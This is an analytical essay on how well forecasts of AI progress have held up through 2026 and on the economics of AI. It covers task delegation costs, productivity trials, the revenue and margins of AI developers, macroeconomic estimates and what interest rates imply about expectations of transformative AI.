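In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Someone who read "six months" in their forecasts as 6 to 18 months would have done well.

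Revenue in the table is annualised, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
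| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd made the two benchmark forecasts in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most people on the same panel. Todd didn't expect a FrontierMath score of 97% until 2030, but models came close to it more than three years early. *AI 2027* predicted unusually fast progress and still underestimated revenue, although Todd reports that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

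Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points per period gives 10% after three more periods, while doubling each period gives 32%.

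The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced its model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

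At least one group of forecasters did not consistently underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked for predictions of AI test scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but they were 13 points too low on computer use and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. The median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026. The two surveys may have counted results differently, but the comparison suggests it is too strong to say that "almost everyone" underestimated progress.

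### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra published the 24-hour forecast on 14 January 2026 and judged it much too low on 5 March. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, with ten months of the year still to go. METR's suite then had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but it solved only four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

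Later evidence makes the January forecast look better than Cotra thought in March. In November, recent models completed tasks of about 40 hours, a working week, on METR's new suite. That matches the 80th percentile of the January forecast. Extending Opus 4.6's 12 hours with METR's 3.6-month doubling time gives about 80 hours in December. Both figures are above the January median but below the March guess, so Cotra may have raised the estimate too far. The comparison is uncertain because METR changed the tasks, and the March guess was about tasks like the old ones.

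Cotra also doubted that the question would stay meaningful. People can divide a month-long software project among colleagues, which they can rarely do with a one-hour debugging job. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and a 500-hour horizon would mean little. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. A forecaster who uses the time horizon should therefore say in advance which tasks count and how the forecast will be settled if nobody can measure the answer.

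### Aschenbrenner's essay of 2024

Reviewers have examined Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) unusually closely. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later founded a hedge fund of the same name. The 165-page essay argued that growth in computing power and better algorithms were each roughly tripling effective compute every year, and that if both trends continued, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

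*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026), published in March, evaluates the essay's main claims. Anthropic's Claude checked them against evidence it found online, and Google's Gemini criticised the results in two rounds. Harris supplied the instructions and edited the presentation, so the evaluation is a useful first check but not an expert audit. The last column below updates its verdicts.

| Claim in the essay | Harris's verdict, March 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
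|---|---|---|
| Investment and algorithms keep growing at the trend rate | ahead of forecast | correct so far |
| Models soon master the science questions in GPQA | benchmarks broadly as forecast | correct |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | behind, at $60 billion | correct for OpenAI and Anthropic together, late for either alone |
| Open-source models fade | wrong | wrong |
| AI works as a "drop-in" remote colleague by 2027 | not yet | open |
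| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | behind | open |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | unresolved, but more credible | open |

The GPQA claim was specific enough to check. The best model scored about 60% when the essay appeared, against about 80% for specialists, and Aschenbrenner expected models to beat the test within "the next generation or two". The best score was close to 90% within about a year.

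Whether the revenue forecast was accurate depends on how it is read. Harris compared the best available figure of $60 billion with a forecast of $100 billion. One reader objected that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially before April. OpenAI and Anthropic then reached $100 billion between them by July. But reading notes on *Situational Awareness* describe the forecast as $100 billion for a single big technology company. Anthropic had passed $40 billion in May and was at about $65 billion in September, so on that reading the forecast missed its date by a wide margin. In October Anthropic reached $81 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). The forecast now looks off by several months, a modest error for one made two years ahead.

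Even Anthropic underestimated its own growth. The newsletter *Tracking the Singularity* (2026) reports that the company had planned for tenfold growth and saw 80-fold growth in the first quarter of 2026. The 80-fold figure only makes sense as an annual rate, because annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

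Aschenbrenner now forecasts that the two companies will together pass $1 trillion in annualised revenue by the end of 2027. That requires about sevenfold growth in roughly a year, or a doubling every four to five months. Anthropic's revenue took about five months to double between May and October, so both companies would have to grow about that fast for another year, from a much larger base. 凤凰网 reports that professional investors typically expect $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic alone. In one of Aschenbrenner's scenarios for reaching $1 trillion, 50,000 business customers each spend $20 million a year.

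The essay was much better on technology than on politics. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counted eight technical and infrastructure predictions that had clearly come true by May and eight others that had failed. The successes included the predictions that electricity would limit American data centres more than chips would, and that natural gas would supply much of that electricity. Dubach reports that Meta, for example, ordered ten gas plants for a single planned site. The failures included a voluntary merger of AI companies, trillions of dollars from Congress and tighter export controls. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls the predicted decline of open-source models the clearest miss, and that error undermines the essay's argument that secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead.

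Nobody can give the essay a Brier score, because its main claims don't include probabilities. If the claim about AI researchers fails, reading "strikingly plausible" as 30% would give it a score of 0.09, while reading it as 90% would give it 0.81.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Early AI researchers made the opposite mistake. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several of the best-known cases. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected humanlike computers by about 2010.

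More recent overestimates concern particular jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, on the conservative site Townhall, that Hinton has since admitted that such predictions about jobs were wrong. Forecasts for driverless cars were also too optimistic. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service in 2021, but it closed the venture developing them in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car.

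Many of the recent underestimates are about benchmark scores, while the forecasts about radiologists and cars are about deployment, the use of AI in ordinary work. Answering 94% of research-level mathematics questions sets a record, but a car that completed only 94% of its trips safely would be too dangerous to use. Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job, and a hospital has to decide who is responsible for mistakes. The blog post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for "general purpose technology", compares AI with steam and personal computers. Both took decades to have a wide effect, as did electricity in factories, because businesses first had to reorganise their work.

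AI researchers make the same distinction when they forecast. In one large survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, so part of this 69-year gap may come from the wording.

The distinction doesn't explain everything. Simon and Minsky were wrong about what machines could do, long before anyone could deploy them, and they had no measured trend to extend. Revenue and AI-assisted work are forms of deployment, yet forecasters underestimated both. Software spreads faster than driverless cars, which need new equipment and a regulator's permission. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The record therefore suggests raising forecasts of test scores, being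 less sure about software sales, and allowing much more time for changes that need new equipment, permission or reorganised workplaces.

### How far to correct the next forecast

If recent forecasts have been too low, that is a weaker reason to raise every new forecast than it would be if the errors were independent. Suppose an unbiased forecaster is equally likely to be too high or too low on each of five questions. If the questions are unrelated, the chance that all five forecasts are too low is 1 in 32, so five such misses would be good evidence of bias. If all five depend on whether the fast trend since 2024 continues, the chance is close to 1 in 2. Todd's explanation suggests that the real case is closer to the second, because scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and revenue all rose during the same 18 months, partly for the same reasons.

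The choice of forecasts also affects the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and by September only one of the five it had settled had come true. The misses included claims that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions each year and grades all of them the next. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. That record is harder to distort because the editors chose the predictions before they knew the answers. But readers can infer little about skill from the 48% success rate unless they know how difficult the predictions were.

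Bold forecasters who turn out to be right also get more attention. If 1,000 commentators each guess the answers to five even-odds questions, about 31 will get all five right by luck, and people will hear about those 31. Aschenbrenner gave detailed reasons and made many correct predictions, so luck is unlikely to explain them all. But many of these predictions follow from a single assumption, that companies would keep building larger data centres, so they don't count as separate successes. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026) attributes his fund's success, before its large losses in 2026, mostly to having been right about AI early. An essay as bold as Aschenbrenner's that proved wrong would probably have attracted fewer reviewers.

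A group that erred on one subject will not necessarily err the same way on every other. Superforecasters have generally underestimated the speed of AI progress, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that they are the most optimistic group about AI's forecasting ability. Their median date for AI to beat top human forecasters is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The fact that they underestimated AI progress in mathematics is little reason to move their 2028 date earlier.

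A partial correction is more reasonable. Suppose a forecaster expected a time horizon to double twice in the past year and it doubled three times. Adding an extra doubling to next year's forecast would double the central figure. If the forecaster thinks half the error came from a temporary burst of progress, they could add half a doubling instead, which raises the figure by 41%. Todd now suspects that a median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 was too high, which shows the danger of correcting further.

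The correction also depends on how the new forecast was made. A forecaster who still uses METR's original seven-month doubling time has good reason to shorten it. But a trend line fitted to models released since 2024 already includes the unexpectedly fast progress, so shortening its doubling time because earlier forecasts underestimated progress would count the same evidence twice.

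## Working out what a capability gain is worth in money

A higher test score may raise a developer's income a great deal or not at all. To turn a forecast of test scores into a forecast of income, an investor has to estimate how often the model will succeed at customers' own tasks, how much money each success saves them, how much of that saving the developer can charge for, and what the model costs to run.

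### When delegating a task pays

Suppose a person would charge w for a task. One attempt by an AI system costs c, checking the result costs v, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task after all, because models tend to fail the same task repeatedly and a second attempt would add little. The customer pays for the attempt and the check every time, and pays the person only when the attempt fails, so the average cost of delegating is

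c + v + (1 − p) · w

This is less than w when

c + v < p · w

The average saving is the difference between the two sides. If w = $400, p = 0.5, c = $20 and v = $60, the left side is $80 and the right side is $200. Delegating saves $120 on average, even though half the attempts fail.

The formula also gives the lowest success rate at which delegating pays, (c + v) / w, which is 20% here. A model that improves from 5% to 15% triples its success rate but is still worth nothing to this customer. Improving to 25% makes delegation worth $20 a task, and every ten points after that add $40. A developer's income from a type of work can therefore start suddenly even if success rates rise steadily.

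The cost of checking matters more than the price of the model. With the other figures unchanged, the saving disappears once a check costs $180, or 45% of what the person charges. On a verifiable task, an automatic test can make checking almost free, and the lowest success rate at which delegation saves money falls to 5%. On a judgement task, an expert may have to work through the whole problem to know whether the answer is right. If checking costs as much as doing the work, delegation can't save money at any success rate. The low cost of checking code is one reason programming became a large market for AI before most other professional work.

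The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. If it misses a share m of them, and each missed failure costs L, the average saving becomes

p · w − c − v − (1 − p) · m · (L − w)

The last term uses L − w because nobody pays the person to redo work that seems correct. If the check misses one failure in ten, delegating the $400 task loses money when a missed failure costs more than $2,800.

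| Change to the example | Average cost of delegating | Saving on the $400 task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $280 | $120 |
| The model's price falls to $1.50 | $261.50 | $138.50 |
| The success rate rises to 80% | $160 | $240 |
| Checking costs $200 | $420 | −$20 |
| The check misses a tenth of failures, at $5,000 each | $510 | −$110 |

People make undetected errors too. If the person's mistakes would cost $100 per task on average, having the person do the task costs $500. The saving in the original example then rises by $50 rather than $100, to $170, because the person still does the task in the half of cases where the AI fails.

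A benchmark score is a poor substitute for p if the benchmark accepts work that a customer would reject. METR's *Notes* report that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems scored by automatic tests, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. A model that passes 80% of the tests may then succeed only 40% of the time, which would reduce the saving in the example from $240 to $80. METR adds that this result may understate what agents can do with better instructions or human feedback.

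### What happens to productivity in real work

A randomised trial measures directly how long people take with and without AI, so there is no need to estimate each term of the formula. METR ran one between February and June 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of its design. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. At that rate, work that would have cost an employer $400 without AI cost $476 with it, not counting the price of the tools.

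METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with separate results for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
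| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone aren't enough to conclude that AI helped. But METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

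Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 70% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six. The average saving is 31%, but if the developer submits only the last six, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR also had trouble timing developers who worked on something else while an agent was running. It concluded that AI probably speeds up developers more than it did in early 2025, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much.

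METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the *value* of the work was only a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the time saved is worth little if the display hardly matters to the project.

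Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know the earlier research on overestimation, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It found published work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

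Even a true threefold gain in coding speed need not make a team three times as productive. If coding takes up a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. With f = 30% and s = 3, that is only 1.25 times. Even if coding took no time at all, the job would become just 1.43 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it.

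Data from software teams fit this account. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites an analysis by CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code. The analysis covered 28 million runs across thousands of teams. Activity rose 59%, but the median team made 7% fewer changes to the main version of its software. A few very active teams could account for much of the rise, so the two figures don't necessarily describe the same teams. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports a more favourable result from DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, which linked AI adoption to faster delivery but also to more instability.

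The heaviest users may gain much more. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have therefore more than doubled what each researcher contributes. That gain in value is far smaller than the gain in code, but still very large for a workplace tool.

Customer spending is further evidence, since companies have more reason to be careful with their budgets than with their survey answers. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by even 100% a year. Spending on this scale is hard to explain if the tools are useless, but it doesn't show how much customers gain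 beyond the price, and some may still be experimenting.

### Whether longer tasks cost too much to run

A model can often do better on a hard task by reasoning for longer or making more attempts, and both use more computing. If developers have lengthened time horizons mainly in this way, c may have risen along with p. *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) summarises an argument of this kind by the philosopher Toby Ord. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all users, but someone must pay the running cost every time a model does a task. Harder tasks need more reasoning, so they could remain expensive however many customers there are.

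The reply, which gu-log attributes to Epoch AI, is that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Both claims can be true, because the cost of a fixed task can fall quickly while the cost of the hardest task a model can do keeps rising.

A comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests comparing how quickly the AI's running costs double with how quickly its time horizon doubles. Human labour costs grow in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months, and the AI now costs 5% as much as a person for a task at the horizon. If the AI's cost for such a task doubles every 6 months, that share halves each year. If it doubles every 3 months, the share doubles each year and passes 50% in a little over three years. Beyond that point, delegating tasks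 that the AI has a 50% chance of completing would lose money even if checking the work were free.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes in the post that most recent progress probably did not depend on unsustainable increases of this kind. The physics calculations in *TheoPhysEval* also support this, since GPT-6 Astra did about a day of expert work for under $3. But these calculations are short to write down and easy to score. An agent that spends a week exploring a large codebase may use far more computing per hour of human work it replaces.

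Lower unit costs have not reduced total spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has grown faster than computing costs have fallen. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. The supply of computing is also growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power measured in the usual way.

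### Falling prices and who keeps the gain

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every 3.2 months, and an attempt that costs $20 today would cost about $1.50 in a year and 12 cents in two years.

The figure is an average over very different cases. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. For the cost of a correct answer, it cites 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3-fold on another. An investor who applies a single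 rate to every kind of work could be wrong by a large factor after only a year.

Lower AI prices benefit customers with expensive tasks surprisingly little. In the $400 example, a 13-fold fall in price raises the saving from $120 to $138.50, which is less than the customer would gain by halving the cost of checking. But lower prices can make cheap tasks worth giving to a model for the first time. If a person charges $10, checking costs $1 and the AI succeeds half the time, an attempt at $20 loses $16 on average, while an attempt at $1.50 saves $2.50.

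The seller's income from the $400 task falls from $20 to $1.50. To earn the same revenue from a model of fixed ability, the developer has to sell 13 times as much of it each year, or replace it with a better one. Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on replacement. According to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, more than 80% of it comes from models no more than six months old. (An S-1 is the document that a company files with the US regulator before it first sells shares to the public.)

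Competition limits how much a developer can charge for an improvement. A customer with no alternative would pay up to p · w − v, or $140, for an attempt at the $400 task. Suppose a rival model succeeds 45% of the time and costs $2. It saves the customer 0.45 × 400 − 60 − 2 = $118. The better model has to save at least as much, so its developer can charge no more than 140 − 118 = $22. If the rival catches up completely, the price falls towards $2 and the customer's saving rises towards $138.

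Such rivals are often *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model so that anyone can run or modify it. Many companies can offer the same model, which pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models small enough for a consumer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models available. It concluded that a developer would struggle to keep an advantage unless it kept improving its models or offered something else, such as better integration with customers' software.

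A short lead can still be valuable. A customer whose missed errors cost $5,000 each may be willing to pay ten times as much for a model that misses fewer. Switching suppliers also takes work, particularly for a company that has built its software around one model. But customers can leave when another developer moves ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to this, because users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

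Owners of computing power can also take part of the gain. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that Anthropic attributed its lower margin that quarter mainly to buying $5 billion of computing, about half its computing expense, at high short-term prices. The cost of reaching a given score can fall quickly even when the rent for a chip rises, because better models and software get more out of each chip.

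### Revenue and margins in late 2026

The *operating margin*, the profit from running the business as a share of revenue, is the most useful measure of how much the leading developers keep. OpenAI and Anthropic also report an adjusted margin, and Anthropic's leaves out pay in shares and some charitable contributions. The table uses figures from Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and press accounts of OpenAI's figures for investors, collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

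| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | about +$2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, an improvement on 2025, when it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). On the adjusted figures, the two companies together lost more than $8 billion in a quarter when customers paid them $27 billion.

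The revenues are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts all the money from sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, the first method gives revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, and the second gives revenue of $80. The profit is the same, but the first method makes revenue look larger and the margin smaller.

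Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, of which about $22 billion was a non-cash loss from revaluing notes and other financing. Investors can exchange the notes for shares, so Anthropic must record a larger obligation when its value rises. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year.

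These results already show price competition. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Had customers bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. OpenAI gained ground in the same quarter, which Bloomberg attributed to new models, aggressive price cuts and more sales of agents.

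Investors would also like to know the *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, because it would show whether a developer makes money on each sale before paying for research. Anthropic's computing expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, but Sacra warns against calculating a gross margin from this figure because it also includes training and research. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a reported gross margin of 40%, with $2.7 billion spent on serving customers and $4.1 billion on training. These two costs were about 150% of that year's revenue of $4.5 billion, so computing expense has fallen sharply relative to revenue.

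If more than 80% of an AI developer's revenue comes from models released in the past six months, a high gross margin is less reassuring than it would be at an ordinary software company. A developer that stopped training new models would soon lose most of the profit from its existing ones. Training would therefore be closer to a running cost than to an optional investment.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, Williams (2026) considers the reason for this the biggest open question about the company's finances. Exponential growth may resume, or demand for its coding tools may be nearly saturated. The answer affects the margin as well as revenue, because Anthropic has committed to buying computing for years but, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for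 billions in compute*, most buyers of its models are free to leave whenever they like.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Economists disagree enormously about how much AI will add to output. The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and applies a calculation much like the delegation formula to every task in the American economy. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI could affect (20%) by the share of those that would be profitable to automate within ten years (23%), the average saving in labour costs (27%) and labour's share of the cost (about 53%):

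0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0066

The result is a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year figure to about 0.5%, because the tasks that AI takes on later will be harder to learn than those in the early experiments.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole process of automation. Companies invest in computing, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and companies invest part of it in more computing. Under the default settings, the world economy eventually grows by more than 20% a year, compared with about 3% recently. Epoch AI offers the model as a way to explore assumptions, not as a precise forecast.

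Larger inputs to Acemoglu's calculation can't close the gap between these estimates on their own. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved half the labour cost of each, the calculation would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.53, or about 13% over ten years. That is twenty times the original result but only about 1.2% a year. The larger difference is that in GATE the economy can add AI workers without limit. Human labour grows slowly because people take two decades to raise and educate, but a company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the computing power.

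How much those copies add depends on the work that still needs people. Suppose AI does half of all tasks for free, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and everyone whose work AI has taken over moves to the other half. Output can then double, which is growth of about 7% a year if it takes ten years, but it can't rise further until AI takes on more tasks. If AI can do 99% of tasks, output can rise up to a hundredfold. The economy-wide estimates therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about whether, and how soon, AI will do nearly everything. A software team that can write code faster than it can review it faces the same limit.

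By 2026, some of Acemoglu's inputs looked too low. According to Todd's review, people were already doing 5.7% of work tasks with AI help at the end of 2025. Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI would profitably affect only 4.6% of tasks after ten years, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because AI can help with a task without saving money on it. The 27% saving also looked low because it came from experiments with early chatbots, which could not carry out long tasks on their own.

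Revenue gives another rough check. OpenAI and Anthropic took in $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion, or about a third of 1% of American output. If customers gain another $108 billion a year beyond what they pay for the tools, the total benefit is already about half of what Acemoglu expected after a decade. But part of the revenue comes from other countries, and the assumption about customers' gains is generous if METR's trials are more accurate than its survey.

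The 2026 data show nothing like the growth that GATE predicts. AI has not had a large effect on total output or employment, and the largest cloud companies' investment of nearly $700 billion for the year is far below the trillions that would be optimal under GATE's default settings. This counts against a very early transformation, but it is weaker evidence against a later one, because GATE predicts extreme growth only after AI has automated a large share of all work. Productivity statistics can't confirm the low estimate either, because a gain of 0.07% a year is far smaller than the normal variation from one year to the next.

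## Comparing the forecast with market prices and choosing assets

A correct forecast about AI earns nothing extra if prices already reflect it, so an investor has to be right about something that other buyers and sellers don't expect. Few of them publish forecasts, but their expectations affect prices. Interest rates on long-term government bonds should respond to AI that transforms the whole economy, while a company's share price depends on its future earnings.

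### Interest rates and transformative AI

The *real interest rate* is the interest rate minus inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should rise if investors expect AI either to make people much richer or to kill them. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. If fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, the interest rate has to rise. In its simplest form, the relation is

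r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, including the yearly risk that they won't be alive. σ measures how willing they are to shift consumption over time. If σ is high, a little interest is enough to persuade people to postpone consumption.

With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, which is close to normal for a rich country. Chow and colleagues define beneficial transformative AI as technology that raises growth above 30% a year, and growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points even without extra growth. The size of the growth effect is very uncertain, since economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, which gives a real rate anywhere from 16% to 151% at 30% growth.

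Chow and colleagues tested the relation by comparing real interest rates with professional forecasts of ten-year growth in many countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in real rates, and none of the growth forecasts in the data was near 30%.

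A bond price averages over what investors think might happen, so a modest chance of explosive growth should raise the yield only modestly. (A bond's *yield* is the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it to the end. It falls when the price rises.) Suppose the real rate is normally 2%, and there is some chance that it jumps to 31% five years from now. A ten-year bond that makes a single payment, protected against inflation, would then have these yields:

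| Chance of explosive growth in five years | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 6.6% |

Under these assumptions, a yield below 3% is incompatible with a general belief that explosive growth has a 50% chance of happening. But it's hard to tell from the yield whether people think the chance is 2% or 10%, because many other things move real yields by half a point.

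Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, when real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets were underestimating it, an investor could profit by betting that real rates would rise. Someone who expected extinction would have gained much less from being right, because the only benefit would have been spending the money sooner.

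### When the argument fails

There is a third possibility, which is that real rates don't respond to expected AI in the way the simple formula implies. Uncertainty is one reason. If people are unsure how much they will be able to consume, they save more as a precaution, and the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of consumption growth. If σ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, the last term lowers the real rate by eight points. AI that might bring either great wealth or mass unemployment could therefore have little effect on rates.

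Another reason is that the gains may go to relatively few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models an economy where people differ in wealth and AI automates most labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the real return on safe bonds falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. People who own few shares do not expect to become much richer, so they still want safe savings.

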